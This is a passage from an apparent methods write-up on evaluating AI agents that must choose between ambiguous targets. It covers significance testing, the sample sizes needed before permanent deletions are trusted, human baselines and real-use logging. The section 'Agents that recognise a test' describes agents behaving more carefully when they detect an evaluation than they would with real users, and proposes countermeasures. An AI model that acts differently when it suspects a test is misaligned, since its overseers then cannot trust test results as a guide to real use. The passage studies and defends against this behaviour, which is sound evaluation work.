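Agents should attempt the same cases, so that the tester can count the ones on which only one agent fails. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used McNemar's test for this. If b is the number of cases that only the first agent gets wrong, and c is the number that only the second gets wrong, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose two agents make 44 and 22 mistakes on the same 435 cases, and 15 of those mistakes are shared. Then b is 29, c is 7 and the result is 13.4. If they share only 2, the result is 7.8. Shared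 mistakes suggest that some cases are hard for both agents, and excluding those cases makes the remaining difference clearer.

It takes more evidence to show that an agent can safely delete things permanently without asking. Under the earlier assumptions, its chance of error has to be below about 0.4%. To be 95% confident of that, a tester would have to see the agent handle about 750 cases without a mistake, and more if it made any.

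A test needs many different cases as well as repeated runs, because a second attempt at the same case often goes the same way as the first. In EgoUseBench, Gemini had both successes and failures on 17 of the 92 task versions it attempted three times, and DeepSeek on 24. A test should use at least 435 different conflicts and run each one several times. The tester can then report the average error rate and the share of cases the agent handles correctly every time. An agent that is wrong in 10% of runs might always fail on the same tenth of cases, and a developer could look for that pattern and fix it. If its mistakes are random, the agent will get only about 73% of cases right three times in a row.

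### People in the agent's place

Testing human helpers would provide a baseline for the agents' scores. The helpers should receive the same screenshot, mark and text as the agent, and have the same choice between acting, previewing and asking. They should be penalized for questions and mistakes, for example by losing part of a bonus, because people may ask about everything if there is no penalty. Testoni and colleagues' figure of 91% comes from only four people, and it shows that people notice ambiguity, not how often they would interrupt someone to ask about it.

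Testers should judge which target was correct by the record of what the user wanted, not by other people's opinions. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 crowdworkers rate models' replies and found that individual raters agreed only weakly with the average of the others (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). With the user's record as the standard, the helpers' results can show how much of an agent's error rate comes from evidence that nobody could have interpreted correctly.

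If helpers ask far less often than the best policy and still make few mistakes, the calculation has probably left out evidence they use. For example, they might notice from the shape of a circle that the user was in a hurry. The tester could look for such clues and add them to the agent's evidence.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave more carefully when it recognises a test than it would for a real user. A file of only nearly identical pairs of invoices or a long series of requests that all contain a conflict is an obvious clue. The agent could also learn from published examples to ask whenever it sees two hotel bills next to each other.

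Test conflicts should be rare and occur in the middle of ordinary work. If one request in 20 contains a conflict, 435 conflicts require 8,700 requests, most of which can also serve as the matched cases. The tester should keep some files and applications unpublished, and try some conflicts both alone and in the middle of a long session. If the agent asks much more often when the conflict appears alone, its score on isolated cases probably overstates how careful it will be in use, although the long session could also have distracted it.

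The tester can also search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test and report the runs containing them separately. This finds only the runs where the agent writes down its suspicion.

Records from real use are the best check on how an agent handles these conflicts. With users' consent, the developer can log each conflict, what the agent did, and whether the user undid it or repeated the request. These logs will miss mistakes that users never notice, so the developer should also show a sample of users the item they circled and the one they named later the same day, and ask which they wanted.
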